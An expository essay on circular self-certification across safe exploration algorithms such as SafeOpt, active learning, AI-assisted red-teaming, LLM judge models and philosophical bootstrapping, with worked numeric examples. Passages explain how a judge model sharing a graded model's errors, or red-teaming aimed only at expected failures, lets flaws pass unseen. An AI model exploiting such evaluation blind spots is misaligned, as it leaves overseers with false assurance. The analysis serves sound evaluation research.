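# Circular self-certification when a model decides where it is safe to gather its own data

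## How a system's beliefs choose the data that could correct them

Many learning systems gather part of their own data, using their current beliefs (meaning only the estimates they act on) to decide where to look next. The system, or the people who run it, may then cite what it found as evidence that those beliefs were sound, which is circular self-certification. The new data sometimes expose a mistaken belief, but the mistake can also keep the system from gathering the data that would reveal it.

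Suppose a wheeled robot has to learn how fast it can safely drive on an unfamiliar floor. Its builders know only that 0.5 metres per second is safe there. The robot starts at that speed, measures how much grip it has to spare, works out which higher speeds should also be safe, tries one of them, and repeats the process. Eventually it runs out of new speeds to try and reports a limit.

The speed the builders vouched for is the *seed*, the cases accepted as safe or correct before the system gathers its own data. The robot's estimate of how grip falls as speed rises is its belief. A *selection rule* uses the belief to choose what to examine next, and this robot's rule is to try only speeds it already believes are safe. The grip readings are the data. The reported limit is the *certificate*, the claim someone draws from the data about what is safe or correct.

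Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, explain why such a robot needs both a seed and an assumption of smoothness. Without a seed, the first trial may already be the accident. Without smoothness, a reading at one speed carries no information about the next speed up. Their test for a new speed *v* uses a speed *z* that the robot already accepts as safe:

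*l*(*z*) − *L* × |*v* − *z*| ≥ 0

Here *l*(*z*) is the lowest plausible safety margin at *z* given the readings, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the margin could change with speed. The robot may try *v* if the margin at *z* is big enough to cover the largest possible drop between *z* and *v*.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong in two directions without any false readings. Suppose the true margin is 0.8 − 0.5*v*, so the real limit is 1.6 metres per second. The robot assumes *L* = 1, and it always subtracts 0.1 from its readings because its sensor has a tolerance of 0.1 that repeated readings do not shrink. At 0.5 the margin is 0.55, which the robot treats as 0.45, so it allows speeds up to 0.95. From 0.95 it can reach 1.175. Each step is half as long as the one before, so the robot approaches 1.4 but never passes it, and it never learns that speeds between 1.4 and 1.6 are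 also safe. If the builders had instead set *L* to 0.25, half the true rate, the robot would have allowed speeds up to 2.3 metres per second after the first reading, and the mistake would have shown up only when it skidded.

Real robots can follow a less strict rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes a robot that adds its model's uncertainty to its estimate of collision risk and penalizes likely collisions more at higher speeds. The robot therefore drives slowly where it expects a crash or is uncertain, and fast where it is confident the path is clear. Unlike the robot in the example, it can still collect data in places it is unsure about. But it drives fastest where its model is most confident, so if that confidence is misplaced, it may discover the error by crashing at high speed.

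### Four settings

*Safe reinforcement learning* is the general form of the robot's problem. A system must learn by trial and error without any trial breaking a safety constraint. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a larger zone for the system to explore yields a better model of the environment, which in turn permits a larger zone. But all the data come from inside the zone, and the zone can stop growing before it includes everything that is truly safe. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm with convergence proofs, belongs to this family of methods.

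*Active learning* is used when labels are expensive or slow to obtain. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the usual method, in which the learner gets labels for a few random points, fits a classifier, then repeatedly requests the label of the point about which the classifier is least certain and refits. With more queries, the labelled set becomes less representative of the population it came from.

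In *AI-assisted red-teaming*, a language model helps people attack another system to find its failures before someone else does. The attacking model writes prompts or scenarios, guided by a *threat model* (the list of harms, methods and contexts the test is meant to cover) and often by which earlier attempts worked. Another model may judge whether each attack succeeded.

*Automated evaluation* uses a machine to do the grading. The grader is often a *judge model*, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines as a language model that uses criteria or a rubric to assess another model's output. Judge models are cheaper and faster than human graders. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as *ground truth* or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts.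 Ground truth is the correct answer, which should come from a source independent of the system under test.

| Setting | Belief | What the belief selects | Certificate | Error that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reinforcement learning | Which actions avoid harm | The actions the system tries | A zone in which it may operate | Safe actions wrongly ruled out |
| Active learning | The label of each case, and how certain it is | The cases that go to a human labeller | The classifier's accuracy | Cases the classifier gets wrong while sure of them |
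| AI-assisted red-teaming | How the target might fail | The attacks that the red team runs | The target withstands attack | Failures that no attack was looking for |
| Automated evaluation | What a correct answer looks like | The mark each answer gets | The graded model's score | Mistakes that the judge shares |

### Choosing the cases and judging them

The bottom row of the table describes a *verdict loop*, in which the system, or one that shares its errors, decides what the examined cases show. A judge model can see every answer, with someone else choosing the answers, and the process is still circular because the judge's beliefs determine how each answer is classified. The robot is instead in a *selection loop*, where beliefs determine which cases anyone examines, so some errors stay hidden.

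Medicine has separate names for these. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reviews the ways a study can overrate a diagnostic test. One is verification bias. Suppose a scan detects 80 of 100 ill patients, and only patients with a positive scan go on to the reference test that settles the diagnosis. The 20 whom the scan missed go home. The study then records only 80 ill patients, all detected, so the scan appears to miss nobody. Another is incorporation bias, where the test is part of the standard it is measured against. The paper cites a study of scans for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. That study judged the scans against the surgeons' decisions to operate, which the surgeons had made after looking at the scans.

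The repair for one problem does not fix the other. Giving the reference test to a random sample of the scan-negative patients would begin to find the missing 20. In the shunt study, a random sample of patients would change nothing, since the surgeons would still have seen the scans. A verdict from someone who had not seen the scans would help there. An independent verdict would not help the 20 patients who went home, because nobody asks for a verdict on them.

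The same holds for judge models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that when the judge and the model that wrote the answers come from one family, they tend to have similar training data and similar gaps in knowledge, so the judge can give high marks to errors that neither model can recognise. Drawing the test questions at random doesn't fix this, because the judge can still miss the errors in a representative sample. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists three ways the two models can come to agree: each reasoned independently, both met the benchmark in training, or both inherited their habits from a common training pipeline. The agreement looks the same in each case, so it is weak evidence that the marks are right. A judge that gives the same mark every time is not much more reassuring, because it may be repeating the same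 mistake.

In the position paper *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a version of this in ordinary software. An agent consults an "expert" tool that is actually another language model, and the software records the reply as an observation, just as it would a database lookup. They call the result self-licensing and argue that a stronger second model cannot fix it. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a second model whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's does supply evidence. Their objection to the record-keeping is harder to dismiss, since the log no longer distinguishes observations of the world from another model's opinions.

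An *outside check* on how a system selects or grades cases is evidence for which that step does not depend on the beliefs being tested. A check can therefore be outside for one step but not the other. If the usual judge grades a random sample of answers, the sample is an outside check on how the system selects cases, but it does not check how the system grades them. Red-teaming can easily need both kinds of check, because one model may choose the attacks while a closely related model grades them.

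### Coverage

*Coverage* means that every case on which a belief could be wrong has some chance of being examined. Suppose 10,000 cases fall into two regions, 9,000 in region A and 1,000 in region B. A classifier is right about everything in A and wrong about everything in B, and its selection rule sends only cases from A to be checked. The measured error rate is zero, but the true rate is 10 percent. Checking more cases from A would make the estimate more precise but leave it 10 percentage points too low.

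If each case in B now has a 1 percent chance of being checked, about ten will be checked, and all of them will be wrong. Each stands for a hundred cases like it, so the estimate is 1,000 errors in 10,000, or 10 percent. With so few checks, the estimate could easily come out at 7 or 13 percent, but it is correct on average. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) builds a learner on this idea. The learner requests each label with some probability *p* and gives it a weight of 1/*p*, so that labels from rarely checked kinds of case count for more. The paper's guarantee that the learner ends up with the best classifier available to it holds as long as *p* never falls below some fixed level above zero. At *p* = 0, the weight is undefined and the method has no labels to use.

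Coverage affects only which cases are graded. If the grader shares the classifier's mistake about region B, it will mark the ten cases correct and the error estimate will return to zero.

The main difficulty with coverage in safe reinforcement learning is that if every speed has some chance of a trial, the robot will sometimes crash. Safe exploration methods therefore replace the missing trials with an assumption that the environment changes smoothly, so that data from inside the safe zone carry over to places just outside it. Yang and colleagues argue that the zone cannot grow without some such assumption. But the assumed rate of change is itself a belief. Data from region A can show that the rate is wrong in A, but they cannot reveal a sudden change that begins in B.

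### The errors each rule leaves alone

A *false alarm* is the belief that a safe thing is unsafe, and a *false all-clear* is the belief that an unsafe thing is safe. A system that acts only where it believes it is safe avoids whatever it wrongly considers unsafe, so it never gets the data that would correct its false alarms. It does act on its false all-clears, and it learns about those through accidents.

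Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this lopsidedness the hot stove effect. They were writing about people and organisations, which tend to repeat what has worked and so give up too early on options that do badly at first. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes the same problem in lending, where applicants whom a model keeps rejecting never get to show whether they would have repaid. The lender cannot tell which rejections were mistakes, because it has no repayment data for any of them. Approving a few rejected applicants at random would provide some of that data, though it can also put people into debts they cannot repay.

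This can happen even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that merely takes fewer samples of an option it thinks poorly of. Suppose the option's true value is zero and the learner starts with two readings. If they average +1, it takes ten more, and the expected overall average falls to 1/6. If they average −1, it takes only one more, and the expected overall average recovers only to −2/3. The unlucky start therefore leaves a larger error than the lucky one. Denrell also shows that a learner that takes more samples after a bad start ends up, on average, with too favourable an estimate. This should worry anyone planning a red-team exercise, because if most of the effort goes where the first few probes found trouble, a dangerous area that happened to pass its first probes gets little further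 attention.

Active learning selects cases the system is uncertain about, so it misses *confident errors*, which are cases the system gets wrong with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the more common name, unknown unknowns, and gives a simple example. A classifier trains on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier learns to use colour. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. A rule that selects only uncertain pictures for labelling will miss every white dog. Finding these errors requires true labels for pictures the system classifies confidently, so someone has to pay to check answers that look correct.

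Whether a mistake survives depends on the rule for choosing tests as well as on the mistake itself. Suppose a robot is wrongly certain that 2 metres per second is safe. If it drives at any speed it believes safe, it will soon reach that speed and skid, but if it tests only speeds it is unsure about, it won't try that one. Many safe exploration methods combine the two rules and test the speeds the robot is least sure of among those it believes safe. During exploration, such a robot never tests speeds it wrongly believes are unsafe, and it is unlikely to test a speed it is wrongly certain is safe. It then skids after someone has certified it and put it to work.

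## Arguments about vouching for a source with its own reports

Philosophers have studied the verdict loop in a very simple case, that of a driver and a petrol gauge. Jonathan Vogel introduced the driver, Roxanne, in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Her gauge is in fact reliable and she believes whatever it shows, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much petrol she has. She decides to find out about the gauge by looking at it often. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes her reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

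1. The gauge reads "full". She can see this.
2. The tank is full. She believes this because of the gauge.
3. The gauge is right on this occasion. This follows from 1 and 2.
4. The gauge has been right every time. She has gone through steps 1 to 3 on many days, with various readings.
5. The gauge is reliable. She infers this from its record.

Vogel called this *bootstrapping*. Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, since a broken one would have produced the same perfect record. They disagree about which step in her reasoning is wrong. Vogel used the case to argue that reliabilism is false. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to accept every step.

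Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that the problem can arise even without step 5, the most obvious place to look for the error. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can go through steps 1 to 3 with a single reading and deduce that the gauge is reliable, without using induction.

Step 3 is hard to reject because it follows from the two steps before it. This inference relies on *closure*, the principle that if someone is justified in believing some things, and can see that they entail another, then she has justification to believe that too. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, asks what Roxanne should think about step 3 if closure fails here. She believes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, so it would be odd for her to stay agnostic about whether the reading is correct.

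That leaves step 2. It may be good enough for deciding whether to buy petrol, but Roxanne also uses it as a second measurement. At step 3 she compares the reading with a belief that she copied from the reading, so the two cannot disagree. After ten days she has ten matches, none of which tests the gauge. To test it, she needs a separate measurement of the fuel level, such as one from a dipstick.

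### Cohen's dilemma

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. He argued that such a theory makes it too easy to know that a source is reliable. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, repeats one of Cohen's examples. A table looks red, so I conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is not a white table under a red light. I seem to have ruled out misleading lighting without checking the lamp.

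The alternative is that a source yields knowledge only once we know it is reliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, explains the appeal of this view for perception by noting that it is hard to see how we can trust perception if we have no justification for thinking it reliable. But we would then have to establish perception's reliability through another source, whose reliability we would also have to know first. We have only so many sources, so eventually we come back to one we have already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this circle to the ancient sceptics, who concluded that we should suspend belief.

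Melchior adds a third way out, on which Roxanne can know that the tank is full but not that the gauge is right about it. This gives up closure, so he calls the problem a trilemma. The philosopher Crispin Wright proposes that we are entitled to rely on a few basic faculties, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable. Titelbaum notes that Wright would still demand such evidence for a petrol gauge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wright's case is mostly practical. We cannot inquire into anything without taking something for granted, but that does not make what we take for granted true.

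Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, argues that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable depend on each other simultaneously, so neither has to come first. This avoids the regress, but James Van Cleve's complaint about similar views seems to apply. If the reasoning is the same as before, getting both kinds of knowledge at once does not make either harder to get.

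The threat of scepticism is much weaker for gauges, because we can check them with a dipstick. The dilemma is most serious for sources that we cannot check without relying on them.

### What the circle fails to do

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, named the problem and took perception as his main case. Suppose someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. I can check by looking for myself or by setting up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. However much equipment we add, the check still relies on someone's senses. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from it, and he thinks memory and reasoning are probably basic as well.

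He distinguishes this *epistemic circularity* from ordinary circular argument, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. Suppose I list a large sample of perceptual beliefs, find that 97 percent of them are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not among my premises, but I had to rely on perception to mark the beliefs as true, so I was already taking its reliability for granted in practice.

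Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and justification requires only reliability, then the premises are justified and so is the conclusion. But he complained that the result is useless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later remark that it offers "a stone instead of bread", because a crystal-ball gazer can likewise argue that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. The argument can be made for good and bad sources alike, so it doesn't help us decide which to trust.

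In *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, Bondy draws a stricter conclusion from the same fact. He argues that because many unreliable sources can support themselves in this way, a circular argument never justifies belief in a source's reliability. If we already had some reason to trust the source, the argument adds nothing to that reason.

Others think the only fault is that the argument can't persuade, since someone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premises too. They are right about the doubter, but this can't be the only fault. Roxanne still doesn't know at the end of the week whether the gauge works, even though nobody in her case doubts it.

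Barnett compares Roxanne with Raymond, who visits an island where everyone is a knight, a knave or a fool. Knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and believes him when he says yes. Barnett calls this *self-verification*, because the stranger speaks directly about his own reliability, whereas Roxanne's gauge shows only the petrol level. He argues, with some qualifications, that Roxanne and Raymond both go wrong by trusting a source they had no prior reason to think reliable, which would be a mistake whatever the subject. Philosophers who think we may sometimes trust unchecked testimony cannot accept this explanation, so they must find some other fault in what Roxanne and Raymond do.

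Suppose the stranger is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool. Knights and knaves will both say yes, and fools will say yes half the time. After a yes, the chances are 40 percent knight, 40 percent knave and 20 percent fool. The chance that his next answer is correct is 0.4 for the knight plus 0.1 for the fool, or 50 percent, the same as before Raymond asked. So the yes makes it less likely that the stranger is a fool, but it gives Raymond no more reason to trust his next answer.

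### Counting the evidence once

Jonathan Weisberg's 2010 diagnosis is a rule called No Feedback, which Beddor (2026) states in full in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*. Suppose I infer some intermediate beliefs from my data and then use them to support a conclusion. The argument fails if the data would not make the conclusion probable enough without those beliefs. Roxanne's data are the readings, her intermediate beliefs are about the tank, and her conclusion is that the gauge is reliable. The readings alone do not support that conclusion strongly enough, and she cannot make up the difference with beliefs she inferred from the readings.

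The rule also helps reliabilists reply to Vogel. Briesen presents this reply in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. Bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process, because people can apply it to bad gauges as easily as to good ones and it will approve them all, so reliabilism need not accept it. Vogel had asked how a chain of reliable steps could be unreliable as a whole, and by Weisberg's rule, the fault lies in the inductive step. Vogel also objected that we can describe Roxanne's process narrowly or broadly, and get a different reliability each time. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty in every case, so bootstrapping adds no new problem. He concedes that reliabilists who reject bootstrapping cannot use it to answer a sceptic who asks whether their beliefs are justified.

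*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions would stop Roxanne. Beddor makes the rule look less like a special ban by deriving it from the ordinary Bayesian requirement to update on all the evidence. If the gauge gives a particular series of readings, Roxanne's confidence on Saturday that it is reliable should equal the confidence she had on Sunday, conditional on those readings. The beliefs she formed about the tank along the way make no difference, because they contain no further evidence.

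This seems the better way to understand the rule, but its results depend on what Roxanne believed on Sunday. If she was already convinced that only a reliable gauge could produce such readings, she can follow the rule perfectly and still end up certain of something false. Beddor discusses a similar case, in which a man's starting beliefs make him less confident that the next emerald will be green with each green one he sees. He updates correctly given those beliefs, but his predictions get steadily worse.

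### Inquiries that cannot come out the other way

Titelbaum thinks there may be several things wrong with bootstrapping, and he isolates one. Roxanne can predict before she starts that she will find a match every day. If bootstrapping worked, she would be running what he calls a *no-lose investigation*, which meets three conditions:

- She has no justification for the hypothesis at the start.
- She knows that the inquiry will not give her justification for rejecting it.
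- She knows that if the hypothesis is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

His other example is a king who hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is false. The king therefore knows that he will hear tales of seduction either way. The rumour is in fact true, and so is every story, but it would still be absurd for the king to think that the stories had confirmed the rumour.

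Vogel had considered and rejected this sort of objection. He pointed out that whatever process I use to judge whether I am conscious could only answer yes, yet I surely do know that I am conscious. Titelbaum replies that I never begin without justification for believing that I am conscious, so the first condition fails.

Titelbaum lists several ways to rule out no-lose investigations, but each requires a substantial concession. They include scepticism, giving up closure, and accepting something like Wright's free entitlement. The remaining option is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. Roxanne could then finish her week, notice that she still had no justification for trusting the gauge, and infer that it must be unreliable, so her investigation could have had a negative result. Reliabilists will not like this option, since on their view a person may be unable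 to tell whether a process is reliable.

In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (2013), Steup defends some circular reasoning. He thinks a critical listener can reasonably use a witness's own testimony to judge the witness when the testimony is long and detailed, because it gives the listener a lot to examine. We have to do something similar with memory, since we cannot argue that memory is reliable without using it. But he calls it foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to trust a witness only because the witness claims to be reliable.

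The petrol gauge example supports him more than the usual telling suggests. Bondy points out in a note that a real driver sees the needle fall as she drives and rise when she fills up, which is some evidence that the gauge works. Titelbaum has to remove that evidence by imagining that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds petrol every day, so that the readings form no pattern. Without the brother, Roxanne could tell that the gauge was broken if the needle stayed at "full" for 500 miles.

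Checking a source against its own reports catches only some faults. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman pointed out that if our eyesight went wrong at random, we would notice the contradictions, but if it went wrong systematically, everything might fit together and we would go on trusting it. Similarly, a fuel gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high will still fall as the car is driven and rise when it is refuelled.

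### How much a pass is worth

A Bayesian calculation shows how far these points matter in practice. Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and a reliable one passes a given test with probability 0.99. The rule for updating after a pass is:

new odds = old odds × P(pass | reliable) ÷ P(pass | unreliable)

If the source tests itself, an unreliable one might pass with probability 0.9, because the fault that spoils its answers also spoils its marking. A pass then raises the odds that the source is reliable from 1 to 1.1, and confidence from 0.50 to 0.52. If an unreliable source would pass an outside test with probability only 0.3, a pass on that test raises the odds to 3.3 and confidence to 0.77.

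| Test | Unreliable source passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne's comparison | Always | 0.50 | Cannot fail |
| One self-test | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Ten self-tests with one shared error | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Ten self-tests with independent errors | 0.35 for all ten | 0.72 | 0.13 after any failure |
| One outside test | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

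In the row for the shared error, the same flaw determines all ten results, so a source that passes once will pass every time, and the other nine passes add nothing. Real repeats may differ a little. Suppose a reliable source that passed once always passes again, while each repeat has a one in a thousand chance of exposing an unreliable one. Nine more passes would then raise confidence from 0.524 to 0.526. Even ten self-tests with entirely separate errors provide less evidence than one outside test.

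Bondy's claim that a circular argument adds nothing is therefore right about Roxanne, whose comparison cannot fail, but slightly too strong for a self-test that can fail. Passing the self-test is weak evidence, raising the probability only from 0.50 to 0.52, while failing is strong evidence, lowering it to 0.09. Because the chance of passing is 94.5 percent and the chance of failing is 5.5 percent, the average probability after the test is still 0.50. More generally, a Bayesian cannot expect an inquiry to make her more confident on average, so if one possible result would raise her confidence in a hypothesis, another must lower it.

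How often a bad source would pass is important and easy to misjudge. Someone who thinks the rate is 0.3 when it is 0.9 will put the probability that the source is good at 0.77, when the evidence supports only 0.52. The source's own passes do not reveal this mistake, and neither do passes from a second source with the same fault, as can happen when one language model grades another.

### Thermometers without a standard

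Melchior doubts that using a second instrument avoids the circularity. He argues that if we could use two thermometers to establish that both are reliable, Roxanne could treat her gauge on Monday and her gauge on Tuesday as two sources and use each to confirm the other. He is right about the gauge, because any fault it has on Monday will probably still be there on Tuesday. But two thermometers of different construction may have different faults, in which case their readings can differ.

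*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how scientists improved real thermometers in roughly this way. The early investigators had a problem much like Roxanne's, but no equivalent of a dipstick to check against. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they would have had to compare its volume with the true temperature, which they needed a thermometer to know.

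Investigators began with the sense of touch. Early instruments showed only whether something was getting warmer or colder, and people trusted them because they mostly matched touch. People then used the instruments to correct touch in particular cases. If I keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the instrument gives one reading. Such instruments also helped to show that water freezes and boils at fairly steady temperatures, which gave investigators two points for a numbered scale. With better thermometers, they found that the temperature of boiling water varies more than they had thought, and that the steam above it is steadier. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start from a standard they have not justified, use it to build a better one, and then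 use the new standard to correct the old.

Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water could agree at the fixed points of 0 and 100 degrees and still differ in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read about 44 and the water one about 26. At least two of them had to be wrong, but nobody could look up the true temperature to find out which.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was accurate. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another when he varied how he made them. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, partly because the glass expands too. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

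When two thermometers in the same bath gave different readings, Regnault knew that at least one was wrong, even without knowing the true temperature, because one body cannot have two temperatures at the same time. He also varied the things most likely to cause errors. If he had made every mercury thermometer from one batch of glass, they might have agreed closely, but he would have learned very little from their agreement.

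A good thermometer had to agree with others of its kind, but agreement did not prove it accurate. All the air thermometers could have shared an error that came from the air itself, and to a small extent they did. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale that did not depend on the properties of any substance, and his experiments with James Joule showed that the air thermometer needed slight corrections.

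## Convergence proofs for safe exploration

Regnault could heat his thermometers well past the range where they agreed, because a wrong reading did no damage. A system that learns what is safe by trial has less freedom, because the trial that reveals a mistake may also cause an accident. Computer scientists have nevertheless proved that some of these systems can start from a small set of actions known to be safe and learn a great deal with very little chance of an unsafe trial. The proofs assume that the system is given certain numbers that it has no safe way to measure itself.

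### A prediction with an error bar

Most of the proofs use a *Gaussian process*, a method that predicts an unknown function's value everywhere from readings at a few points, with an error bar on each prediction. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives the example of a function that measures how close a robot comes to an obstacle under each setting of its controller.

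The user first chooses a *kernel*, *k*(*x*, *x*′), which describes how closely related the values at two points are. A common choice equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kind of kernel, one reading *y* at *x* = 0, and noise of variance *s*², the prediction and its standard deviation are:

mean(*x*) = *k*(*x*, 0) × *y* ÷ (1 + *s*²)

sd(*x*) = √(1 − *k*(*x*, 0)² ÷ (1 + *s*²))

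With the kernel exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/2), a reading of 0.8 at *x* = 0 and a noise variance of 0.01, the prediction is 0.79 ± 0.10 at *x* = 0 and 0.48 ± 0.80 at *x* = 1. At *x* = 3 it is 0.01 ± 1.00, almost the same as with no reading.

The reading *y* appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the standard deviation, however many readings there are. The width of the error bar depends on where the readings are taken and on the kernel and noise level the user chose. A surprising reading therefore moves the prediction but leaves the error bar as narrow as an expected reading would. Users often refit the kernel as data arrive, which allows surprises to widen the error bars, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) notes that guarantees for this practice are emerging only slowly.

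### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which searches a finite list of options for the best one and tries only options whose value it expects to be at least some threshold *h*. One of their applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could hurt the patient. The algorithm works as follows:

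1. The user supplies a seed of at least one safe option.
2. For each option, SafeOpt computes a lower bound, mean − *β* × sd, and an upper bound, mean + *β* × sd. It keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so the interval never widens.
3. It certifies an option *x*′ if some option *x* that it has already certified satisfies lower bound(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.
4. It lists the certified options that are worth trying. Some could enlarge the certified set, because a value as high as their upper bound would certify something new. Others could turn out to be the best option.
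5. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.
6. It adds the reading to the Gaussian process and returns to step 2.

*L* is the Lipschitz constant, the same limit on the rate of change as in the robot example. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to handle several safety constraints separate from performance, because a controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot dangerously.

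The number *β* sets how many standard deviations the bounds allow for. Fiedler and colleagues give the formula that most recent analyses use:

*β* = *B* + *R* × √(2 × (*γ* + 1 + ln(1/*δ*)))

*R* describes the size of the noise, *δ* is the failure probability the user will accept, and *γ* is the most that the readings so far could have revealed about the function. *B* is an upper bound on the function's *norm*, which measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. A function with sharp turns has a high norm because building it from smooth, kernel-shaped bumps takes tall bumps that nearly cancel each other out.

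With *B* = 2, *R* = 0.1, *γ* = 5 and *δ* = 0.01, *β* is about 2.46. Making *δ* a hundred times smaller increases *β* only to 2.55, while raising *B* to 10 instead increases it to 10.46. So when the noise is small, how cautious the procedure is depends mostly on *B*.

The original paper used an older formula with much larger constants. For the same *γ* and *δ*, it would give error bars of about 700 standard deviations by the tenth query, leaving almost nothing to certify. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting *β* to 2, 3 or 4. This gives up the guarantee, and their simulations show that it can lead to unsafe trials.

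### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the seed is safe, *L* and *B* are at least as large as the true rate and the true norm, and the noise stays within its stated limits. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, SafeOpt never tries an option below the threshold and, after a finite number of queries, recommends an option whose value is within any user-chosen accuracy *ε* of the best in the *reachable set*.

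The reachable set starts as the seed and gains every option that the rule would certify if the seed's values were known to within *ε*. The same step then repeats from the enlarged set until nothing new qualifies. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that learns values only to within *ε* could certify anything beyond this set.

In the proof, the intervals of the options worth trying keep shrinking as long as the certified set is not growing. Once they are all narrower than *ε*, either the next query enlarges the set or SafeOpt has already certified everything reachable. The set can grow only a finite number of times because the list of options is finite. Halving *ε* at least quadruples the number of queries in the bound.

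The readings come from the world, not from the system's own judgments, so there is no verdict loop. There is still a selection loop, but it is harmless under the theorem's assumptions. The probability 1 − *δ* accounts only for unlucky noise, not for the chance that *L* or *B* is wrong. If engineers are 90 percent sure that both numbers are right and set *δ* to 0.01, the theorem supports about 89 percent confidence in a safe run (0.9 × 0.99).

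Even when every assumption holds, SafeOpt never finds a safe region that unsafe points separate from the seed. If the value at *x* is high enough to certify *x*′, it is also high enough to certify every point on the straight line between them, so the certified set cannot jump across a gap. *GoSafe* (2021) adds a backup controller that can take over during a trial, which permits bolder experiments, but it finds the best setting overall only if that setting lies within its own safely reachable set.

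### A run along one line

Suppose the threshold is 0, *L* is 1, the readings have no noise, and the system explores to the right from a seed at *x* = 0, where the value is 0.8. The value at distance *d* from the seed should be at least 0.8 − *d*, so the system certifies everything up to *x* = 0.8. At each step, it queries the edge of the certified region.

| Query at | Value | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
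| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

If *L* = 1 is correct, everything up to 1.6 is safe. The value might dip below 0 just past that point and recover to 0.9 at *x* = 3, but the system will never detect this. The guarantee permits this kind of false alarm, in which the system excludes a safe point.

If the true rate is 2, the first step could give a reading of 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.8, which is an accident. The circularity returns here because one reading at the seed gives no information about slope, so the decision to try 0.8 rested entirely on the belief that *L* = 1. The reading at 0.8 can refute that belief only by being an accident, because any fall steeper than 1 over that distance takes the value below 0. A smaller first step, to 0.3, could have returned 0.2 and revealed a slope of 2 while the system was still safe, but only if the function is already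 steep near the seed.

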